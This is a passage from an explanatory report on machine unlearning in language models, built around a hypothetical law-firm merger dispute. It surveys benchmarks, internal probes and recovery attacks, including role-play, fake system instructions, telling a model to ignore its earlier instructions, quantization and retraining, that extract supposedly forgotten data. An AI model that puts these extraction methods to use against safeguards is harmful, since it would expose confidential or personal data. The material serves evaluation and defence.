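Gradient ascent and NPO calculate the forget loss from output probabilities alone. Suppose two sets of weights give A's memo the same tiny probability, and so have the same forget loss. The first set retains nothing about the memo. In the second, the early layers still compute how the memo continues, but the last layer blocks it. If blocking the memo disturbs the rest of the model less than removing it, the second set has a lower retain loss, and the algorithm will favor it.

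Experiments suggest that this happens. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that many leading methods appear to succeed mainly because the features in a model's last layer no longer line up with the classifier that uses them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes models whose behavior perfectly matched that of an ideal unlearned model, but that easily regained the unwanted abilities after fine-tuning.

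RMU changes the model's internals, but it makes the model respond to the memo with noise, which a model that had never seen the memo would not do. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) therefore classifies RMU as obfuscation. It would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to make a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. By that standard, gradient ascent and NPO are suppression, and methods that use substitute answers are editing or refusal.

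### How TOFU scores forgetting

The best-known benchmark, *TOFU* (2024), compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. It consists of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from this dataset. Testers fine-tune one model on all 200 authors, and a retrained reference model on all except those to be forgotten, usually 1%, 5% or 10% of the total. They then apply an unlearning method to the first model and compare the result with the reference model.

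The comparison uses a truth ratio for each question *q* about a forgotten author:

$$R(q)=\frac{\text{average over wrong answers of } p(\text{wrong}\mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}{p(\text{correct}\mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}$$

The exponent turns each probability into an average per token, so long answers don't score lower just because of their length. Suppose the expert asks for A's ceiling price, and the model gives the true figure a per-token probability of 0.60 and the wrong ones 0.06 on average. The truth ratio is then 0.1, which suggests that the model knows the price. A model that never saw the file might assign all the prices similar probabilities, giving a ratio near 1.

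The tester collects the ratios from both models and runs a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test measures the difference between the shares of the two models' ratios that fall below it, then takes the largest difference. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Some papers report its base-10 logarithm, so −2 means a p-value of 0.01.

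*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) explains forget quality as a measure of whether the two models' behavior on the forget set is "statistically indistinguishable". A forget quality of 0.95 means that the test did not detect a difference, not that the models are 95% likely to be the same. A test with few questions can miss a large difference.

Suppose the largest difference between the two sets of ratios is 20 percentage points. With 40 questions (1% of TOFU), forget quality is about 0.40 and the method appears to have worked. With 200 questions it is about 0.0006, and with 400 it is about 0.0000002. *TULIP* (2026) uses a benchmark closer to the merger file, where the model must forget one sales contract between two companies. The forget set has 20 questions, so even a difference of 40 points would score 0.08 and pass, since the usual cutoff is 0.05. A firm could therefore raise its forget quality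 by asking fewer questions.

We would still expect a clean model to score high. TOFU compared models retrained on different parts of the data and found forget quality between 0.77 and 0.99 on the forgotten authors. So a very low value is good evidence that unlearning failed, but a high one is weak evidence that it worked. To make the test useful to a judge, the firm should say in advance how large a difference would be harmless, then use enough questions to show that the real difference is smaller.

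*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality also depends significantly on whether the tester uses the original correct answer or a paraphrase. An expert testing for the ceiling price should therefore try several phrasings of the answer.

### Scores in 2026

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a dozen methods on TOFU. The table shows some of its results for models that had to forget 20 of the benchmark's 200 authors. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and EASE is the paper's own method. Model utility measures how well a model still answers other questions.

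| Model | Llama 2 7B: forget quality | Llama 2 7B: utility | Llama 3.1 8B: forget quality | Llama 3.1 8B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | below 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| SimNPO | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| EASE | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

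NPO did badly on one model and fairly well on the other, while SimNPO did better on the first. A firm therefore can't rely on a method's published score if it uses a different model.

EASE has the best forget quality in the table, but it doesn't change the original model's weights. It trains two small helper models, one on the forget set and similar retained examples, and the other on the similar examples only. When generating text, EASE subtracts the first helper's token scores from the original model's and adds back the second's. If the firm used EASE, the original weights would still hold everything they held before, and the firm would also have a new helper model trained on A's file. TOFU measures outputs, so neither fact would lower EASE's score.

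The headline score in these comparisons is even further from measuring removal. Cong and colleagues follow *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared toolkit that standardizes benchmarks and compares eight methods on ten metrics. Their aggregate score works out as the harmonic mean of a memorization score and a utility score, and leaves out forget quality. In the test above, EASE and the retrained model both scored 0.63 on Llama 2 7B. When the model had to forget only two authors, EASE scored 0.67 and the retrained model 0.64, which is not an improvement if the aim is to match the retrained model.

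Different measures can also rank methods differently on the same answers. With ten authors to forget on Llama 2 7B, SimNPO had a forget quality of 0.99 and EASE had 0.92. But when Cong and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each method's truth ratios and the retrained model's, where zero means identical distributions, EASE was much closer, at 0.016 compared with 0.268 for SimNPO.

A second benchmark, MUSE, tests models on news articles and Harry Potter material. It measures whether they can still repeat the text or answer questions about it, whether a membership test still detects it, and how useful they remain. On the news articles, the original model scored 57.9 for verbatim memorization. The model retrained without the articles still scored 20.2, because a model can predict some of an article's wording without having seen it. Gradient ascent reduced the memorization score to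 0, but it also reduced the model's utility to 0.

The privacy score in MUSE compares a model's membership test results with the retrained model's, so the ideal score is 0. The original model scored −98.7 and NPO scored +108.9. NPO overshot, making the forgotten articles look even less like training data than they did in the test of the retrained model, which was not trained on them.

Overshooting could expose A's secret. Suppose the firm suppresses the ceiling price so strongly that the model ranks it last among 200 plausible prices. Anyone who can read the probabilities might notice that one ordinary figure is strangely unlikely, and guess why. If the model ranked $340 million 90th before fine-tuning, it should rank it near 90th after unlearning. An expert who checks only that the price is no longer near the top would miss the problem.

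These benchmarks usually ask about forgotten and retained information separately. Cong and colleagues also wrote 232 questions that each asked about one forgotten and one retained author. A small Llama model's word overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.374 before unlearning, 0.365 after SimNPO and 0.282 when retrained. B's lawyers are likely to ask mixed questions like these, for instance about A and the supply contract at once.

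### Looking inside the model

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, checked whether information survives in a model's activations after unlearning. They gave texts to the model before and after unlearning and recorded the activations in its final hidden layer. For each version of the model, they trained a simple classifier on these activations to tell whether a text belonged to the forget set. They pushed the two classifiers to agree, then calculated how much their shared predictions revealed about membership in the forget set. They call this amount residual knowledge and measure it in bits, with a maximum of one bit because the question has only two answers.

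The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. The last column converts the bits into the accuracy of an equally informative classifier, assuming that half the texts are in the forget set and that the classifier is equally accurate on both halves.

| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 | 86% |
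| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 | 79% |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 | 72% |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 | 66% |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.002 | 53% |

Results for two other model families were similar. SimNPO and RMU had nearly the same forget quality, although SimNPO left almost twice as much residual knowledge. On Google's Gemma model, RMU had a lower forget quality than NPO but left less than a third as much residual knowledge. Goel and colleagues also found that residual knowledge predicted the success of later attacks better than a membership test did.

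The 0.08 bits measure membership, so they show that the model still responds somewhat differently to forgotten text. They don't show that the model kept 8% of the forgotten facts, or whether anyone could learn an author's birthplace or A's ceiling price from it. The retrained model serves as a control, and its near-zero result suggests that the classifiers were not just recognizing the subject of the text.

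The measure is also a lower bound, because a more powerful classifier, or one that read earlier layers, might detect more information. A high value is therefore strong evidence against the firm, but a low one doesn't clear it. RMU's result needs particular caution because RMU scrambles activations, so the final layer could contain little usable information while earlier layers or the weights still hold more.

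### Damage to other knowledge

Unlearning methods also damage knowledge they are supposed to preserve. Wu and Zhou scored how easily a model could complete its training answers exactly, with higher scores meaning more easily. For Llama 2 7B, RMU reduced the score on the authors to be forgotten from 0.81 to 0.17, but it also reduced the score on the authors to be kept from 0.84 to 0.30. NPO reduced the score on the kept authors to 0.47, and gradient ascent reduced it to 0.42. RMU's broader utility score fell only from 0.62 to 0.52, so a firm that reported utility alone would hide much of the loss.

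Unlearning can also damage a model's general knowledge. When Wu and Zhou used RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama 2 7B, its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell from 57.9% to 50.3%.

Concentrating on the tokens that carry the unwanted facts reduced the damage. When a weighted form of gradient ascent was applied to only the 20% of tokens most closely tied to those facts, the model still scored 0.68 on the remaining authors, while its score on the forgotten ones fell to 0.09. In the merger file, this would mean targeting the price in the board paper and leaving the ordinary sentences around it alone.

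Material that resembles the forget set is most at risk. Cong and colleagues prove that if a model retrained without A's file would give certain answers to a prompt with probability *ρ*, and the firm's method holds their probability to *α* or less, the two models must differ by at least *ρ* − *α* on that prompt. For example, a retrained model might complete a standard governing-law clause correctly 90% of the time because a thousand other contracts contain it. If the firm suppresses A's copy until its model completes the clause only 1% of the time, the two models differ by at least 89 percentage points. But if the firm suppresses only the exact wording of A's memo, the model can still paraphrase it.

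The firm therefore has a reason to choose gentle unlearning settings. Its lawyers want a model that still understands mergers, and the other 499 clients may have paid for one. The expert should examine the settings as well as the scores, and run every test on the version of the model that B's lawyers will use. Otherwise the firm could show that the model forgot by testing a heavily damaged version, then show that it is still useful by testing a lightly treated one.

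### Removing data and preventing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that achieving removal doesn't achieve suppression, or the reverse. Even after removal, a model may output something resembling the removed data. They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse but no unlicensed copyrighted images of him, and the model can still draw something very like him. The bank's copy of A's board paper could cause the same problem.

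Suppression can be the better choice when the only concern is that users will see the information. If B's lawyers can use the model only through the firm's software, nobody else gets the weights, and the firm doesn't train the model again until the lawsuit ends, a secret that never affects an answer can't harm A. A filter could also block the price whichever file it came from, whereas a model retrained without A's file could still learn it from another file. The filter would leave the other clients' material intact.

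Bogen and colleagues think that output suppression is often what people really want, and that reasonable but imperfect efforts may satisfy some laws. They cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from users in member states, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data. Yoon and colleagues agree that suppression is often sufficient for controlling outputs. They object only when researchers present it as removal, or when the information must stay inaccessible after the model changes.

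Suppression has two weaknesses in the merger dispute. The first is that a filter has to contain the secret or a way of recognizing it. If the filter blocks $340 million and lets every other price through, B's lawyers can find the ceiling by typing in prices until the filter blocks one. To prevent this, the firm would have to block all discussion of A's ceiling price, including wrong figures.

The second is that the model can use information without disclosing it. Disqualification law allows some screens because the screened lawyer stays off the case. A suppressed model would work on the case, more like a lawyer who advises B while promising not to mention what she learned from A. Even if she kept the promise, A's secrets could shape her advice.

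Yoon and colleagues recommend testing whether a model retains what it learned from the forget set, as well as the text itself. The expert could invent several hundred negotiations, name A as the opponent in half of them, and ask both the suppressed model and the version from before fine-tuning for advice. If only the suppressed model tends to recommend waiting until the last week in negotiations against A, B is still benefiting from the merger file, even if the model never quotes an email.

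## Attempts to recover data after unlearning

A more direct way to check a claim of unlearning is to try to recover the data. If the expert extracts A's ceiling price from a model that has supposedly unlearned it, the firm's benchmark scores no longer matter. If she fails, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough her attempt was. The methods she can try depend on her access. B's lawyers can only ask the model questions, but someone who holds the weights can also compress the model or train it further.

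### Persistent questioning

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on TOFU's invented authors and used it to compare six unlearning methods. Two of the methods steer the model through its prompt without changing its weights. Their forget quality fell to almost zero as the forget set grew, so the researchers attacked only the other four: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, a relative of NPO that also rewards plausible alternative answers.

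A second language model wrote the attacks. It took 40 questions about two authors the first model was meant to forget and presented each in eight ways, including role-play, claims of authority, fake system instructions and a passage for the model to complete. When an attempt failed, it reworded the prompt and tried again. A third model compared each answer with the correct one and scored the leakage from 0 to 1, with any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

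| Method | Forget quality | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.92 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.92 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.77 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | | 87.5% |

These rates are hard to interpret because the study reports no attack on a model that never saw the two authors. Some of the answers are easy to guess. In the paper's main example, the SimNPO model gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from his name. Another question asks for his gender. Repeated attempts also give a model that is only guessing several chances to be right.

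The judge made mistakes too. A human who checked ten of its decisions agreed with seven. In one of the three disputed cases, the model answered that the author's parents were an architect and a journalist. The judge scored the leakage at 0.74, although the parents were a florist and a game developer. Gupta and colleagues defend the judge by showing that its scores closely track word overlap with the true answers. That defense is weak, because the wrong answer about the parents also shares most of its words with the right one.

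Other answers are much harder to explain as guesses. The AltPO model correctly stated that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, and the NPO model exactly reproduced a 27-word sentence about another author's parents. So at least some of the data survived unlearning, though this study doesn't show how much.

Disguising the questions may have mattered less than the headline result suggests. The plainest attack, which asked for a full factual answer, succeeded 78% to 83% of the time. Either the models would have answered many plain questions anyway, or the judge was counting guesses as leaks. Running the attack on a model never trained on the confidential data would have shown which explanation was right.

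Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages and asked them without any disguise. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (3%) counted as leaks. They warn against comparing this directly with the 73% to 84%, because they measured the multilingual leaks by word overlap. They give no multilingual rate for the model before unlearning, and that model may already have been bad at answering in Hindi or Japanese. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* describes other studies in which unlearning in one language did not necessarily carry over to others. The 3% is therefore poor evidence that B's lawyers would learn nothing by asking in German, the language with the most leaks.

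B's lawyers also wouldn't have the attack's judge, which had the true answer and could tell the attacker when to stop. If they pressed the model for A's ceiling and got six different prices, they wouldn't know which was right, though they might sensibly pick the most common one.

A firm that only instructs its model to withhold information has much weaker protection than one that trains the model to withhold it. *DUET* (2026) tested a model whose prompt began with text that suppressed answers about Harry Potter. The text lowered the model's score on the answers it was supposed to forget from 40.0 to 4.5, but when the testers told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, the score rose to 37.6. DUET's own method trains the same refusals into the weights, and in the same test its score rose only from 6.0 to 7.3.

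### Asking the model to reconsider

Chatbot users often tell a model that its answer is wrong or ask whether it is sure. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether these replies bring forgotten answers back. They used gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. After unlearning, most of the models scored about 25% on a multiple-choice exam with four options, the score expected from guessing.

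When a model got a question wrong, the researchers told it so and removed its answer from the options, so a random guess would then be right a third of the time. On the second try, models treated with gradient ascent or NPO chose correctly 51% to 68% of the time, compared with 35% to 37% for those treated with RMU.

B's lawyers couldn't copy this test exactly, because they don't know which answers are wrong. But they could bluff by telling the Llama model treated with NPO that every first answer was wrong. Its second answer would then be right about 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a guesser who changed its answer. They could also just ask the model to reconsider, which raised the scores of the Llama models treated with gradient ascent or NPO from about 25% to between 41% and 53%. The equivalent Zephyr models improved less, to between 25% and 37%.

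Conversation before the test question had a smaller effect. Asking the model several questions on the same or another subject, with feedback on each answer, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points at most. For the Llama models, even a conversation about sociology recovered some of the unlearned biology knowledge.

However, gradient ascent and NPO had also reduced the models' scores on MMLU, the general exam, from about 56% to between 23% and 30%. The models had largely stopped answering multiple-choice questions correctly on any subject, and no firm would want to use them in that state. The follow-up questions may have done more to restore their general ability to take an exam than to expose knowledge that unlearning had specifically hidden.

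RMU did much less damage to MMLU scores, and its models' accuracy barely changed when they were asked to reconsider. Pan and Wang suspect that the accuracy held steady because the models were rigid, not because they had forgotten. The Llama model treated with RMU changed its answer only 18% of the time when told it was wrong, while the original model almost always did. The RMU models' MMLU scores also fell from about 55% to about 24% once a conversation had included the biology they were meant to forget. If a firm's model broke down whenever someone mentioned A, it would be of little use to B's lawyers, and they could tell from the breakdown what the firm had tried to remove.

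### Compressing the model

A firm may compress its model to run it on cheaper machines or on laptops. The usual technique, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. With *N* bits for each weight, the compressed weight is

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where Δ is the gap between neighboring values. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4 bits, the gap is 25. If unlearning moved a weight from 30 to 33, both versions round to 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the gap is about 1.6, so 30 rounds to 29.7, 33 rounds to 32.8, and most of the change survives.

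Unlearning usually changes a model only slightly because developers want to preserve its other knowledge. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that a common learning rate for unlearning is a thirtieth of the one Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. They compressed models that had unlearned news articles or Harry Potter novels. Before compression, models unlearned with methods that try to preserve other knowledge retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, which rose to 83% after compression to 4 bits. Compression to 8 bits made little difference.

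They also compressed a model retrained without the forgotten texts. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure word overlap with the true text or answer. "KL" means the method penalized changes to the model's predictions on retained data, and "retain training" means it kept training on that data.

| Model | Novels, verbatim: full precision | Novels, verbatim: 4-bit | News, knowledge: full precision | News, knowledge: 4-bit |
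|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 13.6 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent, KL | 13.0 | 75.6 | 27.1 | 50.9 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 17.9 | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| NPO, KL | 12.4 | 70.9 | 36.6 | 53.7 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 66.0 | 46.1 | 51.4 |

The comparison with the retrained model makes this one of the most convincing recovery experiments. Compression doesn't teach a model any Harry Potter text, and it hardly changed the retrained model's score. So when compression raises the score of a model treated with NPO from 0.4 to 66.0, the text must still have been in that model's weights after unlearning. The news results need more careful interpretation, because the retrained model scored 33.1 through ordinary prediction alone.

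Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report a similar rise on the news articles, from an average of about 13% of the original knowledge to about 54%. They attribute it to the forget loss, which stays low only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, so a small change to them is enough to undo the forgetting. Their remedy simulates the rounding during unlearning and changes only the layers that matter most for the forgotten text. After compression to 4 bits, the models that were still usable scored 28 to 34 for knowledge of the forgotten articles and 21 to 23 for reproducing them. The compressed retrained model scored 36.0 and 18.5, so on these measures the remedy comes close to retraining. However, the unlearned models were less useful, scoring 32 to 39 on the news they were supposed to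 keep, compared with 46.5 for the retrained model.

Other remedies give similar results. Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on the most relevant parts of the model. For three of the methods in the table, this reduced verbatim recall of the novels after compression from 66–76 to 0–16. With the fourth, a score for truthful answers fell from 35.1 to 0.2. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports verbatim scores after compression of 5.8 for the news and 0.9 for the novels. *QUAIL* (2026) reports recovery rates above 80% in some settings, and lower rates after training that made the changes large enough to cross the rounding boundaries.

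Someone with the weights can check for this danger before asking the model any questions. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) counts the share of edited weights that still differ from the originals after rounding. If the firm's unlearning changed a billion weights and almost all of them round back to their old values, the compressed model is nearly the same as the old tainted one. The expert should test the compressed version if B's lawyers will use that one.

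### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Further training is a stronger attack, but it can teach the model the information the expert is testing for. If she trains the unlearned model on A's whole file again and it then outputs the ceiling price, the result doesn't show that the price survived unlearning, because a clean model given the same training would output it too.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell whether retraining recovers unlearned facts or teaches them again. They had a model unlearn a set of facts that don't reveal one another, such as the birth years of invented people. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and asked about the rest. If the model can now give the other birth years, it must have had them already, because it couldn't have worked them out from the retraining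 data. The attack can work because an unlearning method may suppress a whole class of answers, and retraining on some of them lifts the suppression from the others.

The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the true answer to a question, *θ* the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For the merger file, this means that if A's ceiling had been $360 million instead of $340 million, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

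Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B. They tested gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data, RMU, and training on random wrong answers. For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, such as the dates of historical events, they calculated a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the held-out facts}}$$

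Both models first received the same retraining. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat but can't produce 88% on its own. If the original model gets 75% of four-option questions right, a model that guesses and gets 25% right has a recovery rate of 33%.

The birth years are more relevant to the merger dispute, because the model learned them in fine-tuning, just as the firm's model learned A's secrets. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but for the other two methods it stayed below 35%, and therefore so did accuracy. A model that had never learned the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy after similar retraining, and the margin of error was up to 5.5 percentage points. So the attack did little better after those two methods than on a clean model.

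This is some of the best published evidence for a firm that relies on unlearning. Deeb and Roger also checked that their attack could find hidden facts of this kind. They taught a model birth years using only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them using only the second half, so the facts were probably still in the model. Retraining raised accuracy from 35% to 83%. The attack's failure after the other two methods is therefore unlikely to mean that it never works on fine-tuned facts.

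But Deeb and Roger tried only one set of fine-tuned facts, and warn that this set may make unlearning look more robust than it is in realistic settings. An isolated birth year is simpler than a price that appears in forty documents alongside the reasons for it. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining the model on some facts might not recover the others.

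A firm might choose an unlearning method designed to make retraining difficult, such as RepNoise. Deeb and Roger tried more learning rates and training lengths on RepNoise than on the other methods they tested, and recovered about as much information as they did from the original model. If an expert tries only one training run and fails to recover the data, that is very weak evidence that the data is gone.

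### When the test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many recovery tests teach the model the information they are meant to detect. They took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. It became significantly better at answering questions about the other authors, which it had never seen. The questions must have contained patterns that helped it pick the right option. Similarly, an expert who retrains the firm's model on half of A's prices might teach it that A likes round numbers slightly below market value, which would help it guess the other half.

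Prompts can also carry information. One attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer questions about hazardous biology. With about 32,000 possible tokens at each position, the string can hold

$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\text{ bits}$$

Feng and colleagues estimate that recording the answers to 55% of the exam's 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits, which the string can hold. To test whether a string could supply answers in practice, they made a small Llama model memorize the exam, then used that model and seven of the questions to find a string. When they put this string in front of the questions for the original model, which had not memorized the exam, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

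This is a good reason to distrust the attack, but the string doesn't necessarily contain the answers just because it has room for them. In the experiment, the answers could come from the model that had memorized the exam. In the original attack, they could come from the model before unlearning, because the search also optimizes the string to make the unlearned model's activations resemble that model's. The objection is therefore strongest when the attacker has the old model, which B's lawyers don't. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the string just makes a model better at multiple-choice exams.

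Results also depend on the test format. With the optimized string, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when testers took the letter to which it assigned the highest probability, but only 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. Further training restored the letter-based score much better than a score based on the text of each option, especially for NPO. On some tests that required written answers, NPO even seemed to make forgotten information easier to obtain than before. But *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve methods and found that multiple-choice scores often overstate how well unlearning has worked.

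The objection doesn't apply to compression, because rounding the weights adds no information about A. It also doesn't apply to retraining on independent facts if the tester retrains a clean model the same way and shows that it improves less. Deeb and Roger did this for the birth years. They couldn't do it for historical dates because they had no equivalent model that had never learned them, so the 88% depends on their argument that the facts are independent. A tester can also retrain on the whole forget set if she measures how much faster the unlearned model learns it than a clean one. The attacks by Gupta and colleagues probably taught the models little, but without a clean model for comparison we can't distinguish recovery from guessing.

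Differences between test formats mainly weaken negative results. If the firm's model picks A's true price from a list far more often than a clean model does, the price is in the weights, even if the model never writes it out. If the model fails on the list, it might still reveal the price in a draft letter. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats and stating how much information the tester was allowed to supply. They also suggest treating any detection by a memorization test as proof that unlearning failed. That goes too far for the test they use, a search for short prompts, because Cooper and colleagues found that a looser version can flag text a model never saw.

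An expert could adapt Deeb and Roger's design to the merger file. She would list several hundred secrets in it, group those that reveal one another, and retrain a copy of the firm's model on most of the groups. A's opening bid would belong in the same group as its ceiling price, since a model could work out one from the other. She would then test that copy, and a clean model retrained the same way, on the remaining secrets. She would repeat the process with different groups left out until she had tested the ceiling price. Afterwards she would have to destroy the retrained models, because she had taught them A's secrets.

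### Methods that resist recovery better

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tested how fast models relearn forgotten material, using small models that could read English and Korean or do several kinds of arithmetic. The researchers trained a clean model without the Korean, then trained the original model to copy its outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the original model learned it much faster than the clean model. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the clean model.

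One practical method is to unlearn the data in the ordinary way, then distill the resulting model into a new one that starts from random weights. In some experiments, these new models relearned the forgotten material almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the unlearning step had gone badly. In the arithmetic test, for example, the unlearning method RMU left a model that could solve only 62% of the problems it was supposed to remain able to solve.

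Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They called this UNDO. It mixes the unlearned weights with random noise *N*:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

The damaged model then relearns its useful behavior from the undamaged one. A higher *α* destroys more of the old weights, so the data is harder to recover but the repair takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining required, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data instead of all of it.

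That saving matters when the data was in the pretraining set. If a full training run costs $10 million, UNDO would cost $6 million to $8 million. The firm in the merger dispute would spend far less by going back to its general model and repeating the fine-tuning without A's file, for perhaps $200,000. It could distill its unlearned model into that general model more cheaply than into a randomly initialized one, but the two models would then share starting weights, which is the condition for subliminal learning.

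These researchers measure every other method against leaving the data out of training from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) takes this approach to dangerous knowledge in models whose weights anyone can download, and presents filtering the pretraining data as a safeguard that resists tampering. Finding everything to filter is difficult for a developer with trillions of tokens of web text. It is easier for a law firm because it knows which file is A's, though it may still miss copies and summaries elsewhere.

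Some methods that do well on benchmarks offer no protection against a person who has the weights. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) puts all of the unlearning into a LoRA component and leaves the original weights unchanged. On the Harry Potter benchmark, the model's verbatim score fell to zero. But anyone who switches the component off gets the original model back. The paper lists this as a benefit because it makes mistakes easy to reverse. If the firm uses a method like this, it needs to control access to the component as carefully as access to A's file.

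### What B's lawyers could try

B's lawyers are in the same position as the tester who can only ask questions. They don't have the model's weights, a copy of the merger file or anyone to confirm a correct answer. But they have years to ask, and software that can reword a question thousands of times. They also know what the lawsuit has revealed about A, such as its public accounts and any documents the two sides have exchanged. The expert's attacks should start with the same information. She could then compare how often the firm's model and a clean one give the true price. If the true price of $340 million comes up in 60 of 400 attempts with the firm's model and 4 of 400 with the clean one, B's lawyers would have a good chance of spotting it.

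The firm holds the weights, and its engineers may accidentally restore A's data by compressing the model to save money or fine-tuning it on next year's files. So testing the model by questioning alone is enough only if the firm freezes the tested version until the case is over. If the firm wants to keep changing the model, the expert must test each new version or show that the data cannot be recovered even after compression and fine-tuning. If B's lawyers will run the model on their own machines, they will hold the weights too, so the expert must try every recovery method they could use.

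The expert should have the weights in any case. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning attacks tend to recover at least as much as prompting attacks, so if she fails after a serious attempt with the weights, B's lawyers probably won't succeed with questions. But if she recovers the ceiling price only after retraining the model on hundreds of A's other secrets, she has proved that the firm didn't remove it, even though B's lawyers couldn't repeat what she did. The firm would then have to argue that its software screens the price from them, rather than that the price was removed.

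## What courts and regulators have required of trained models

Regulators began ordering companies to delete trained models before most of these tests existed. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered deletion because of how the companies had obtained their data, regardless of what the models retained. European data protection authorities consider what a model retains and expect the developer to have evidence. In copyright cases, the copyright owner usually has to prove that the model holds a copy of the work.

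### Deleting a model because of where its data came from

The photo-storage company Everalbum settled the best-known FTC case in 2021. According to the FTC, the company led users to believe that it would apply facial recognition to their photos only if they switched the feature on, but it was already on for most of them. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum used faces from its users' photos to develop facial recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete every model or algorithm it had developed with those faces, even if the faces were only part of the training data.

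*In the sidelines of the AI conversation* (De Leon, 2025) describes three similar orders. In 2019, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had stopped operating the year before, to destroy algorithms built on Facebook users' data. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built on data that its weight-loss app Kurbo had collected from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The education company Edmodo had to do the same in 2023. Later that year, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the photos from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed with them, and to tell outside companies to delete theirs.

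Everalbum, WW, Edmodo and Rite Aid all settled, so the FTC never had to prove its allegations at trial, and no judge had to decide whether deletion was justified. The settlements show what a regulator can negotiate, which may be more than a court would impose.

A model trained on one wrongly obtained record could fall under an order like Everalbum's, even if it retained nothing from that record. In the language of disqualification law, such an order creates an irrebuttable presumption. But the FTC, unlike a judge who disqualifies a law firm, wanted to stop companies from profiting by misusing people's data, and a company can profit from a model that has memorized none of it. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the Everalbum settlement because earlier ones had let companies keep technology built on improperly obtained data.

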